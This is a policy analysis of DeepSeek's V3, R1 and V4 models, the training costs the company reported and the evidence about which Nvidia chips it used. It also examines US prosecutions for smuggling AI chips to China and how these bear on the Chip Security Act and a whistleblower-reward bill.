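High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading, spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company reported results comparable to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and trained it to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had announced o1, a similar model, only in September 2024.

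By 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and Nvidia had lost more than $600 billion of market value in a single day, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips. Officials in Washington worried that China could catch up despite the limits on chip sales, according to The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*.

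R1 fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than most smuggling cases do, because the public and most politicians learned of it in the same week. Specialists were less surprised. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that the firm had been writing about DeepSeek for months. Much of the alarm was about who had built R1. According to the same analysis, Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month earlier to far less excitement.

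### The $5.6 million figure

The cost claim that helped to shake the markets comes from one small table in the V3 paper. DeepSeek counted GPU-hours, each of which is one chip running for one hour, in three stages. The main training run took 2,664,000, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000. The company then multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

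2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, so the main run would have taken about 54 days. The dollar figure is an estimate of what renting those chips for the successful run would have cost. DeepSeek wrote in the same passage that the figure excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of building a cluster.

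Patel and colleagues compared the figure to quoting one line from a bill of materials as the price of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history, and that its servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, plus $944 million to operate. These sums aren't the cost of V3 either, since DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared the machines and used them for many other projects.

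DeepSeek's report that V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train is easier to believe than the popular reading of the price. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics (2025)* estimates about 2.5 million from the size of the model and its training data. V3 is efficient partly because it uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, or fragment of text. Meta's Llama 3.1, which performed about as well or worse, took 30.84 million GPU-hours on better chips, eleven times as many as V3, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

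R1 added little to the cost of training V3. Patel and colleagues complained in January 2025 that DeepSeek had not disclosed the computing power behind R1, but an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) now gives the numbers. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours on an experimental version and 80 hours on R1 itself, plus 5,000 GPU-hours to prepare data. The total is roughly 147,000 GPU-hours, or under $300,000 at the same rental price. Like the V3 figure, this excludes earlier research.

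### Which chips DeepSeek used

DeepSeek's own account describes no smuggling. The company says it used H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first US controls. The H800 had the computing power of the banned H100 but slower connections to other chips, and Nvidia could sell it to China until the United States tightened the rules in October 2023. DeepSeek also used older A100s to prepare for R1, and High-Flyer had bought 10,000 of those in 2021, before any restrictions.

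DeepSeek's papers are good evidence about the training runs they describe, but they are not an audit of its data centres, and the company had an obvious reason not to mention illegal chips. The V3 paper explains at length how engineers kept chips computing while data moved between them, which reduced delays that the H800's slower connections would have made worse. The independent estimate of GPU-hours supports the reported size of the run but cannot confirm the type of chip.

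Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis looked at DeepSeek's whole stock of chips instead of those used for one training run. They believed that the company and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the House Select Committee on China's report of 16 April 2025, raised the total to at least 60,000 by adding A100s. The committee's breakdown also came from SemiAnalysis, so its total is not an independent estimate.

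| Chip | Estimated number | When Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until the first controls of 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never in practice, because the first controls covered it |

Five-sixths of the estimated stock was therefore chips that a Chinese company could at some point have bought legally. The committee wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips "currently restricted from export". This was accurate but easy to misread, because the restriction on the H20 was one day old. Only the 10,000 H100s strongly suggest a breach of the sales controls, though SemiAnalysis estimated "access" to them, which could include chips in other countries.

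The committee's language about how DeepSeek got its chips became firmer than its evidence. House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the press release for the report, said the chips "may have been" obtained by getting around the controls. Nine days later, the committee's newsletter, House Select Committee on China's *The Select* (2025), stated as fact that Nvidia chips "were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek through shell companies and other sellers. The report cites arrests in Singapore over alleged shipments to DeepSeek, but those arrests don't prove how the company got its chips.

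DeepSeek is also accused of misusing chips it may have bought legally. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that DeepSeek's V3 cluster probably broke an existing rule against using US chips in Chinese supercomputers above a certain size. The argument is based on DeepSeek's own description of the cluster, so it does not depend on anyone having smuggled chips.

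In January 2026, Moolenaar wrote to the Commerce Secretary about Nvidia records that his committee had obtained. He claimed that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek achieve major gains in efficiency (House Select Committee on China, 2026). He quoted passages from the records about an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and about V3 needing only 2.788 million GPU-hours. Both passages appear word for word in the V3 paper, which DeepSeek published in December 2024. Nvidia employees may have been repeating DeepSeek's description of its own work, so the quotations are weak evidence that Nvidia produced the gains. Nvidia said it worked with DeepSeek to promote the AI ecosystem and improve its own products. Moolenaar accepted that DeepSeek had looked like an ordinary civilian company at the time.

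A month later, a senior Trump administration official made the most serious claim, that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, which the United States did not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) does not name the official, who thought the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia but would not explain how DeepSeek had obtained them or how the US government knew. The official may have had good intelligence, but nobody outside the government could check the claim. Reuters reported that Nvidia declined to comment. Punto Informatico's *DeepSeek ha usato le GPU Blackwell aggirando il ban* reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China followed the rules on chip exports.

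In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* found signs of Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies, including both versions of DeepSeek's V4. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, had examined the models' weights, the parameters that the companies had published for anyone to download.

The method relies on the pseudo-random numbers that software fills a model with before training. The software generates them from a starting value called a seed, and their arrangement also depends on how many processing units the chip has. Training changes most of the numbers but leaves a few nearly intact. DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and chip configuration to find those that reproduced the surviving numbers, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô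 hình AI*. He then repeated the test on real hardware for V4-Flash, the smaller version. A Blackwell B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of numbers, 445 of them exactly, while an H100 could not.

This is much better evidence than the official's statement, but it shows only which kind of chip created the starting numbers. DeepSeek could have begun on Blackwells and moved the training to other chips, or rented Blackwells in another country. DePue said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he did not name, had checked his results. By mid-November, no outside group had fully repeated the hardware tests, and the public code did not yet include the data for V4-Pro, the larger version.

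### From R1 to the Chip Security Act

Within days of R1's release, the two leaders of the House Select Committee, Moolenaar and the Illinois Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote a joint letter in January 2025 that included a warning about chip smuggling through Singapore. The House science committee also held a hearing on DeepSeek that spring. Gregory Allen, who had written the CSIS report, said in written testimony that the company "did not come out of nowhere". Another witness, Julia Stoyanovich of New York University, argued against treating the competition as a cold war because people would find cheaper and better ways of doing things, according to NYU's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*.

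The first new restriction came on 15 April, when the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell the H20 to China, which could cost Nvidia $5.5 billion. R1 had strengthened the case for this restriction because models that reason at length need a lot of inference, which means running a finished model. The H20 is good at inference, though weak at training for a chip of its generation. The Institute for Progress had also cited DeepSeek when it called for limits on the H20. But sales resumed later that year, so any support R1 created for the restriction did not last.

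*DeepSeek Unmasked* came out the day after the H20 decision, so it cannot have caused it. On the day the report came out, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi asked Nvidia for information about its customers in 11 Asian countries (Claims Journal, 2025). The report's direct contribution to chip tracking was its eighth recommendation on export controls, which would require companies to install on-chip location verification to get an export licence for chips restricted from countries where diversion to China was a high risk. The report also recommended considering a requirement for chipmakers to track the end users of their products.

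Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act about three weeks later. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, who had just recommended its central measure, helped lead the House version. Its text was broader than their recommendation, covering exports of advanced chips in general rather than only those with a high risk of diversion. In the statements Reuters quoted at the time, Huizenga and Foster spoke about chips falling into the wrong hands and did not mention DeepSeek.

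When the Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill ten months later, in March 2026, the Select Committee explicitly linked it to the DeepSeek report, saying that the bill responded to bipartisan concerns in the report, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Select Committee had an interest in taking credit, but its claim is credible for the House version because the bill's sponsors overlap with the group that wrote the report, and the bill overlaps with the report's recommendation. The link to Cotton is weaker because he was not on the House committee and his staff could have started drafting before the report appeared.

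Think tanks had already worked out the idea in 2024, as the CNAS and IAPS studies show. DeepSeek gave members of Congress a reason to adopt it, and the committee's report made it a bipartisan recommendation. Without R1, a similar bill might still have appeared in 2025 because reports of smuggling were accumulating, but it would probably have had less prominent sponsors or come later.

### V4 and the quieter reaction of 2026

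DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters and can take in about a million tokens at once. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company estimated that V4's reasoning performance was three to six months behind that of the best models. No crash followed this time. Business Today's *Can DeepSeek’s Huawei powered V4 dent Nvidia’s $5 trillion dominance?* reports that Nvidia closed at a market value of $5 trillion on the day of the launch.

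US policy had loosened between the two releases. In January 2026, Commerce replaced a presumption against licences for the H200 with case-by-case review, as Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains. In his letter later that month, Moolenaar used DeepSeek to argue for strict enforcement of the new rule and for limits on Chinese AI models in the United States, but he did not ask for chip tracking.

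No steps comparable to those of April and May 2025 followed V4. The Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Chip Security Act a month before V4's launch. The approval also came a month after the Blackwell allegation, but Asianet Newsable's account of the Select Committee's statement mentions only the 2025 report and two smuggling cases. The next major text, Huizenga's amendment of June 2026, was looser than the original bill. If V4 had created new support for strict tracking, one would expect some sign of it in the amendment.

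Commerce acted twice after the launch, but both steps have better explanations. On 31 May it told companies that they needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad. An anonymous paper about that loophole had been circulating in Washington, according to Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026). On 16 November Commerce issued the rule on data centres abroad that Johnson describes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). DePue had published his study only four days earlier, and a federal rule usually takes much longer than that to write.

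V4 was also less useful to supporters of tighter controls. It was no longer surprising that a Chinese company could come close to the frontier, and officials had been discussing the model for two months before it appeared. DeepSeek had adapted V4 to run on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had warned that this would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States because it could spread Chinese technology around the world. Opponents of export controls could therefore present V4 as proof that the restrictions were creating a competitor.

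But Huawei had not replaced Nvidia. DeepSeek tested one of V4's methods for speeding up chip-to-chip communication on both companies' hardware. In June, Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Huawei chips had helped refine a DeepSeek model, but that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with the more complex work of training.

### Three explanations for DeepSeek's success

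Some people concluded from R1 that the export controls had failed, because DeepSeek had come close to the frontier with fewer and weaker chips, and better algorithms seemed able to make up for the difference. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* argues more cautiously that even the most effective hardware controls cannot completely stop progress. But controls can slow a competitor without stopping it. American companies can also copy DeepSeek's methods and use them on larger clusters, as Patel and colleagues expected. DeepSeek's chief executive said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

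Another explanation is that the controls work but can be evaded. In this account, DeepSeek needed US chips, had trouble buying enough of them and obtained some illegally. The estimate of 10,000 H100s fits this explanation, and so does the Blackwell evidence if the chips were in China.

Patel and colleagues emphasised a third possibility, that the controls had not yet had time to work. DeepSeek had built up its stock of chips before the first restrictions and during the year when the H800 was legal. This explanation fits the evidence best for V3 and R1, because it accounts for every chip DeepSeek described and most of those SemiAnalysis estimated. It also implies that DeepSeek should have fallen further behind as its old chips became outdated and American companies bought newer ones.

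The gap between DeepSeek and the leading developers has not clearly widened. R1 came about four months after OpenAI announced o1, and fifteen months later DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the leading models. This comparison is rough and relies partly on DeepSeek's assessment of its own model. It is also a poor test of how DeepSeek fares with its old stock of chips if the company trained V4 on new Blackwells.

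A list of DeepSeek's chips with their serial numbers, purchase dates and locations would do most to settle the matter. If nearly all of them were A100s, H800s and H20s bought before each ban, the delay in imposing the bans would explain the early models. If the list included Blackwells in Inner Mongolia that Nvidia had sold to a customer in another country, it would confirm a leak. Training records would show whether DeepSeek used those chips for most of V4's training or only to start it. The case that the controls had failed would be much stronger if DeepSeek trained an equally good model entirely on Huawei chips, or repeatedly kept up using only its old H800s.

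Of the three, only a leak supports a tracking requirement. If China can manage without restricted chips, knowing where they are does little to slow it down. If DeepSeek bought its chips legally before the rules changed, location checks would have shown them where they were allowed to be, and the remedy would have been to restrict them earlier. On SemiAnalysis's figures, at most about 10,000 of the 60,000 chips in the report that recommended tracking could have been diverted, unless the buyers of the other types also broke the rules. The Blackwells are a better argument for tracking, but only if they were in China. If DeepSeek rented them in a foreign data centre, a location check would have found nothing wrong.

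## US chip-smuggling prosecutions

Most of what is publicly known about DeepSeek's chips comes from estimates, one unnamed official and traces in published model weights. Criminal cases provide firmer evidence of diversion, because prosecutors have to produce orders, bank transfers, shipping records and messages, and some defendants have pleaded guilty. Between November 2025 and October 2026, the US Justice Department announced at least five cases over Nvidia chips allegedly bound for China, though courts have not yet tested most of the allegations.

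### The Florida indictment

Federal agents arrested four people on 19 November 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) identifies two of them, Hon Ning Ho and Brian Raymond, as US citizens and the other two, Cham Li and Jing Chen, as Chinese nationals. The House Select Committee on China later wrongly described the defendants as three Chinese nationals, in a statement that Asianet Newsable reported.

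Prosecutors allege that the group bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that Ho and Li controlled and that never handled property deals. Raymond's electronics company in Alabama allegedly supplied them. The group sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025, according to the indictment. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The department gives no total value for the chips, but says the group received more than $3.89 million from China.

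All four defendants are charged with smuggling, conspiracy to launder money, and violating the Export Control Reform Act. Each violation of the Act, the main US export-control statute, carries up to 20 years in prison. At the time of the announcement, there had been arrests but no convictions.

### Operation Gatekeeper

On 8 December 2025, the US Department of Justice announced that Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty on 10 October to smuggling and unlawful export activities (*U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*). The local US attorney, Nicholas Ganjei, called this the first conviction in an AI diversion case, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court scheduled his sentencing for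 18 February 2026.

The $160 million figure for which the case is known covers all the H100s and H200s that Hsu and others exported or tried to export. Prosecutors estimated that about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. The full order was for just over 7,000 chips, so at the average price roughly 2,200 would have reached China. That is a small fraction of the number in the largest American clusters, but close to the 2,048 weaker chips on which DeepSeek reported training V3.

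The Wire China reconstructed the scheme from court papers. Hsu bought the chips from Lenovo, which the papers do not accuse of taking part. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that his first purchase, 60 H100 baseboards (circuit boards that each connect up to eight GPUs) for $10.8 million, was for an American customer. A courier flew them from New York to Hong Kong via Singapore, for a buyer in Shenzhen. For the next order, worth $55.6 million, Hsu named a Thai AI company as the end user, but the customer was a Hong Kong logistics firm. BIS agents detained the first 32 baseboards in Atlanta in February 2025.

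The smugglers then moved to warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". Shipping papers described the chips as adapters. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a sworn statement by a BIS agent, describes the investigation. On 10 May 2025, investigators received information about pallets of GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent visited two days later and saw the relabelling, and BIS took the chips. The intended recipients thought the agent had stolen them and offered $1 million for their return if their own inspectors could examine them first.

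Fox alleges that Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, helped organise those inspectors and prepare a false story for BIS. Prosecutors charged Yuan with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act. They charged Fanyue Gong, who allegedly directed the relabelling, with conspiring to smuggle goods. Both pleaded not guilty.

Their trial was due to begin on 15 June 2026, but a change in US policy complicated it. Hours after the department announced the case, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. Defence lawyers argued that records of his deliberations might help prove a client's innocence, and Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to produce internal White House communications, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the exports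 were unlicensed when they took place. Hoyt withdrew the order on the day the trial was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026), but postponed the trial without setting a new date.

Trump's decision to allow some H200s into China also overshadowed the announcement of the prosecution, according to The Wire China. The prosecution was meant to show the danger of those chips reaching China.

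### The Super Micro case

The largest case became public on 19 March 2026, when the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of three people linked to Super Micro Computer, an American maker of AI servers. The indictment doesn't name the company, but Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirmed the connection and noted that the company is not a defendant.

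Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a US citizen, co-founded the company and was a senior vice president and board member. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. Both are citizens of Taiwan. Prosecutors charged all three with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", order servers as if for the firm's own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to Taiwan, then on to Company-1. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and Blackwell-series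 B200 chips.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million of servers allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The department's announcement gives no figure for diversions outside those weeks, but the total was presumably much higher. News reports often give $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled goods, though that is the value of Company-1's purchases. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Company-1 was Thai and that the servers went to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

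As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

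The alleged conspirators had thousands of non-working replica servers to show to visitors. They put some in a rented warehouse for a Supermicro audit in August 2025 and used some of them again for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before the inspection, security cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and attaching them to the replicas and their boxes.

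Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). One was conspiracy to obstruct justice, which was not among the original charges and probably relates to the staged inspection. The court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027. His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not prove what Liaw knew or did. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). The court moved his trial from 2 November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena (Rubenfeld, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, 2026), though some reports in October still gave the old date. Chang remains a fugitive.

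Supermicro's independent directors announced in August that they had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. The company had dismissed some sales, technical support and business development employees for breaking its policies, according to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026). The directors' announcement did not mention the subpoena or the four Supermicro employees whom Taiwanese authorities had detained for questioning in July.

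### A failed order in Georgia and a $300 million case in California

Six days after the Super Micro indictment, prosecutors in Georgia announced charges against three people for conspiring to smuggle goods and violate export controls. The alleged scheme never delivered a chip. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* names the defendants as Stanley Yi Zheng, of Hong Kong, and the Americans Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English.

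In October 2023, English allegedly ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained controlled chips, for about $170 million in the name of a Thai company, and signed a certificate that they were not going to China. After he had paid more than $20 million, a compliance review began, and he asked the seller to copy Zheng and Kelly into the emails. The seller replied that Zheng's company was Chinese and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai company on the list. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the Thai end user, and the sale fell through. In April 2024, English ordered 500 servers from the same seller using a second Thai company, but that sale also failed.

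In the California case, prosecutors say the chips did reach China. On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, in a case involving more than $300 million of servers. Lui allegedly gave American manufacturers false papers, exported the servers to Malaysia and Singapore, where no export licence was needed, and then sent them on to China. One order was for 27 servers with H100s, at about $7.6 million, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Lui faces one count each of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to commit money laundering. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that the alleged buyers included the Chinese government. Both accounts were published just after Lui's first court appearance.

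Few of these cases have reached sentencing. In another California case, a federal court sentenced a Chinese national in June 2026 to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips illegally (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

### Which checks would have exposed the schemes

The answers below assume that the allegations are true and that someone had carried out each check before or soon after the sale.

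| Scheme | Paper check | On-site audit | Location verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Probably, because a property firm with no property business was buying data-centre chips. A supplier who was in on the scheme would not have objected. | Yes, if anyone had asked to see the chips | Uncertain, because the 400 exported chips were A100s, older than the H100s on which engineers have demonstrated pings |
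| Gatekeeper | Probably, because Hao Global had been inactive for years and used a vacant office and a fake address | Yes, because the named customers did not have the chips | Yes, once the chips were running in China |
| Super Micro | Partly, since compliance staff held shipments but insiders worked to release them | Not if the visitor only looked at boxes and serial numbers | Yes, but only after the servers were supposed to be running |
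| Georgia | Yes, and it did | Not needed | Not needed |
| Earthmade | Possibly, if the manufacturers had contacted the named end users themselves | Probably | Yes, because pings can tell Malaysia or Singapore from most of China |

Paper checks work better in these cases than their low reputation suggests. The Georgia scheme failed because two companies asked simple questions about the buyer. Hao Global should have been easy to catch because it was a dormant company with almost no assets ordering $160 million of chips. Lenovo asked about the end user but apparently accepted Hsu's false answer. Sellers also have a financial reason not to look too closely, and in the Super Micro case senior people on the seller's side allegedly helped the smugglers. The day after the indictment became public, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, published *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked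 Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026).

Location verification can work even when the seller suspects nothing and the labels are false, because a chip in a "SANDKYAN" box still holds the key that Nvidia gave it. But pings would detect a smuggled chip only after it arrives, so they would be most useful for blocking the customer's next order. Company-1, for example, bought servers over two years. If the chips in its first shipments had failed to respond from Southeast Asia in 2024, Supermicro would have had a reason to refuse the orders of April and May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China within a few weeks.

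A ping requirement would still have left two gaps. The first is that Company-1 could have claimed its servers were in storage, where boxed chips cannot respond to pings. A rule would therefore need a deadline for switching chips on or a limit on how long customers could store them. The second gap is chips sold inside the United States, as in the Florida and Gatekeeper cases. The Chip Security Act would apply at export, and the June 2026 House text exempts chips on American soil. Smugglers who lie on customs forms are unlikely to install a security mechanism before exporting the chips. The checks would cover these chips only if Nvidia used the same firmware for all its customers. That might be the cheapest way for Nvidia to comply, but the bill does not require it.

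### Audits and dummy servers

The House text accepts audits and company assurances as alternatives to pings. The Supermicro allegations show how both can fail. An auditor who only counts boxes and reads stickers can mistake thousands of replicas for real servers. A company's assurance that all its chips are accounted for is only as reliable as the people who supply the information, and Liaw sat on Supermicro's board.

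An earlier review also missed the alleged scheme. In 2024, after its auditor resigned, Supermicro had a board member examine 11 export transactions. She found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls or knew of any diversion. According to Gerut, court records indicate that the alleged smuggling was already under way. Eleven transactions may have been too few to reveal it, and false paperwork would have made any suspicious ones look normal.

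A chip's signature is much harder to fake than a sticker, and a replica with no working chip cannot sign anything. To pass a remote test, the smugglers would have needed to extract the keys from the real chips. That may be possible for a few chips, but for thousands it would be far harder than faking labels with a hair dryer and stickers. The case is therefore a strong argument for technical checks and against replacing them with ordinary audits.

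Site visits could still work if inspectors tested the equipment. An inspector could choose servers at random, have staff switch them on and ask each chip for a signed reply. This would need few tests. If a fraction *f* of the servers are dummies, the chance of finding at least one in *n* random tests from a large stock is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a tenth of the servers in stock were dummies, testing 29 would give about a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If half were dummies, testing five would give about a 97 per cent chance. The inspector must choose which servers to test, because a "friendly" auditor could test only the real ones.

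The House text doesn't oblige Commerce to require random selection or a working chip, and companies would have reason to prefer a cheaper visit. Supporters can reply that the text already requires reliable verification, and that Commerce could include both conditions in its definition of an acceptable audit.

### The Super Micro case and the Chip Security Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after the indictment became public. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the effort had "gained new urgency". ZDNet Korea (2026) called the case the decisive trigger for the bill's passage through the committee.

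The indictment cannot explain why the bill was on the committee's agenda, because the committee had already planned to take it up. On 3 March, *Action Alert* (2026), from the think tank's lobbying affiliate, FDD Action, urged members to vote for the bill, which the committee was "scheduled to mark up" at its next meeting. FDD Action did not rely on the earlier prosecutions either. Its examples of diversion were the allegation that DeepSeek had trained on Blackwells, an investigation into chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC found in a Huawei processor, and a *Financial Times* report that smugglers had moved more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips to China in three months.

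The sponsor lists show little sign that the autumn cases had changed minds. FDD Action named eight House sponsors, the same number as at the bill's introduction ten months earlier, though its list may have left out later additions. In the Senate, Josh Hawley joined in December 2025, the month of the Gatekeeper announcement, but he might equally have been reacting to Trump's H200 decision. All ten Senate cosponsors on PolicyRisk's list had signed on before the Super Micro indictment.

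Members of Congress used the case in different ways. Representative John Moolenaar praised the Justice Department and the FBI for the charges and also cited the Florida indictment. Bill Huizenga, the bill's lead sponsor, said that some in the industry claimed not to know about smuggling but that there was still a diversion problem to solve. Senator Elizabeth Warren and others asked Commerce to suspend and review all export licences for Nvidia AI chips and servers going to China and Southeast Asia, according to ZDNet Korea.

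The bill's text is better evidence of whether the case influenced House drafters, because the dummy servers had exposed a specific weakness in it. The drafters had accepted on-site audits since July 2025. The version approved a week after the indictment still recognised companies' existing security practices, and the June 2026 amendment kept audits as an option. If the case had influenced the drafters, they might have removed audits, required surprise visits or insisted that inspectors test working chips.

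The June amendment includes an optional duty to report unconfirmed chips and a wider power to demand records, both of which could have helped against Company-1. The sponsors have not publicly linked either clause to the Super Micro case, though the drafters may have had it in mind.

The indictment probably made the bill more newsworthy and a vote against it more awkward. It did not put the bill on the agenda, and the bill's main requirement did not get stricter afterwards. The indictment's effect on the vote is hard to isolate because prosecutors announced the Georgia charges the day before and the bill already had senior supporters in both parties.

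### Whistleblower rewards

The same cases also supported a different remedy, helping investigators find smugglers without changing the chips. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, from Senators Mike Rounds (R-SD) and Mark Warner (D-VA), would pay people who report illegal exports. It passed the Senate in May 2026 and went to the House, at a time when the Chip Security Act had only committee approval.

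Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes how the bill would protect and reward whistleblowers. BIS would have 120 days from enactment to open a secure website for reports. It would have to begin a formal investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. Someone whose original information led to a successful case would receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines collected, funded by export-control penalties. Employers could not dismiss or harass employees for making lawful reports. People linked to terrorism or on sanctions lists could not claim rewards, and federal employees could not claim them for doing their jobs.

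Gatekeeper is the best example in favor of paying informants, because outside information led agents to the New Jersey warehouse. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told The Wire China that someone had reported the scheme "out of the goodness of their heart" and that BIS should be able to pay for such help. The source's identity and motives are not public, so he may be guessing about why they came forward. The alleged Super Micro scheme would have had more potential informants, including Company-1's executives, the workers who repacked the servers and whoever made thousands of replicas. A share of a large fine might have persuaded any of them to report it.

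The size of the reward would depend on whether the guilty party could pay. Hao Global faces a fine of up to twice its gross gain from the offence, but Ganjei described it as a shell company with virtually no assets. An informant against such a firm might receive very little. Rewards should work better against established companies, which have money to pay fines and more employees who know about the offence.

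BIS would also need enough staff to investigate the reports. The Wire China describes a steady loss of employees since the start of 2025, and the bill's 60-day deadline could lead BIS to start more investigations than its remaining agents could finish. A larger budget would help with staffing and with port inspections, such as the one that stopped Hsu's baseboards in Atlanta.

Rewards impose no obligations on Nvidia or its customers, which probably made the bill easier to pass than a tracking requirement. But the Senate vote is no better proof that the Super Micro case changed opinions. Rounds and Warner had introduced their bill in 2025. When Rounds's office promoted it after the vote, it cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals worth more than $100 million each.

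## Diversion through Singapore and Malaysia

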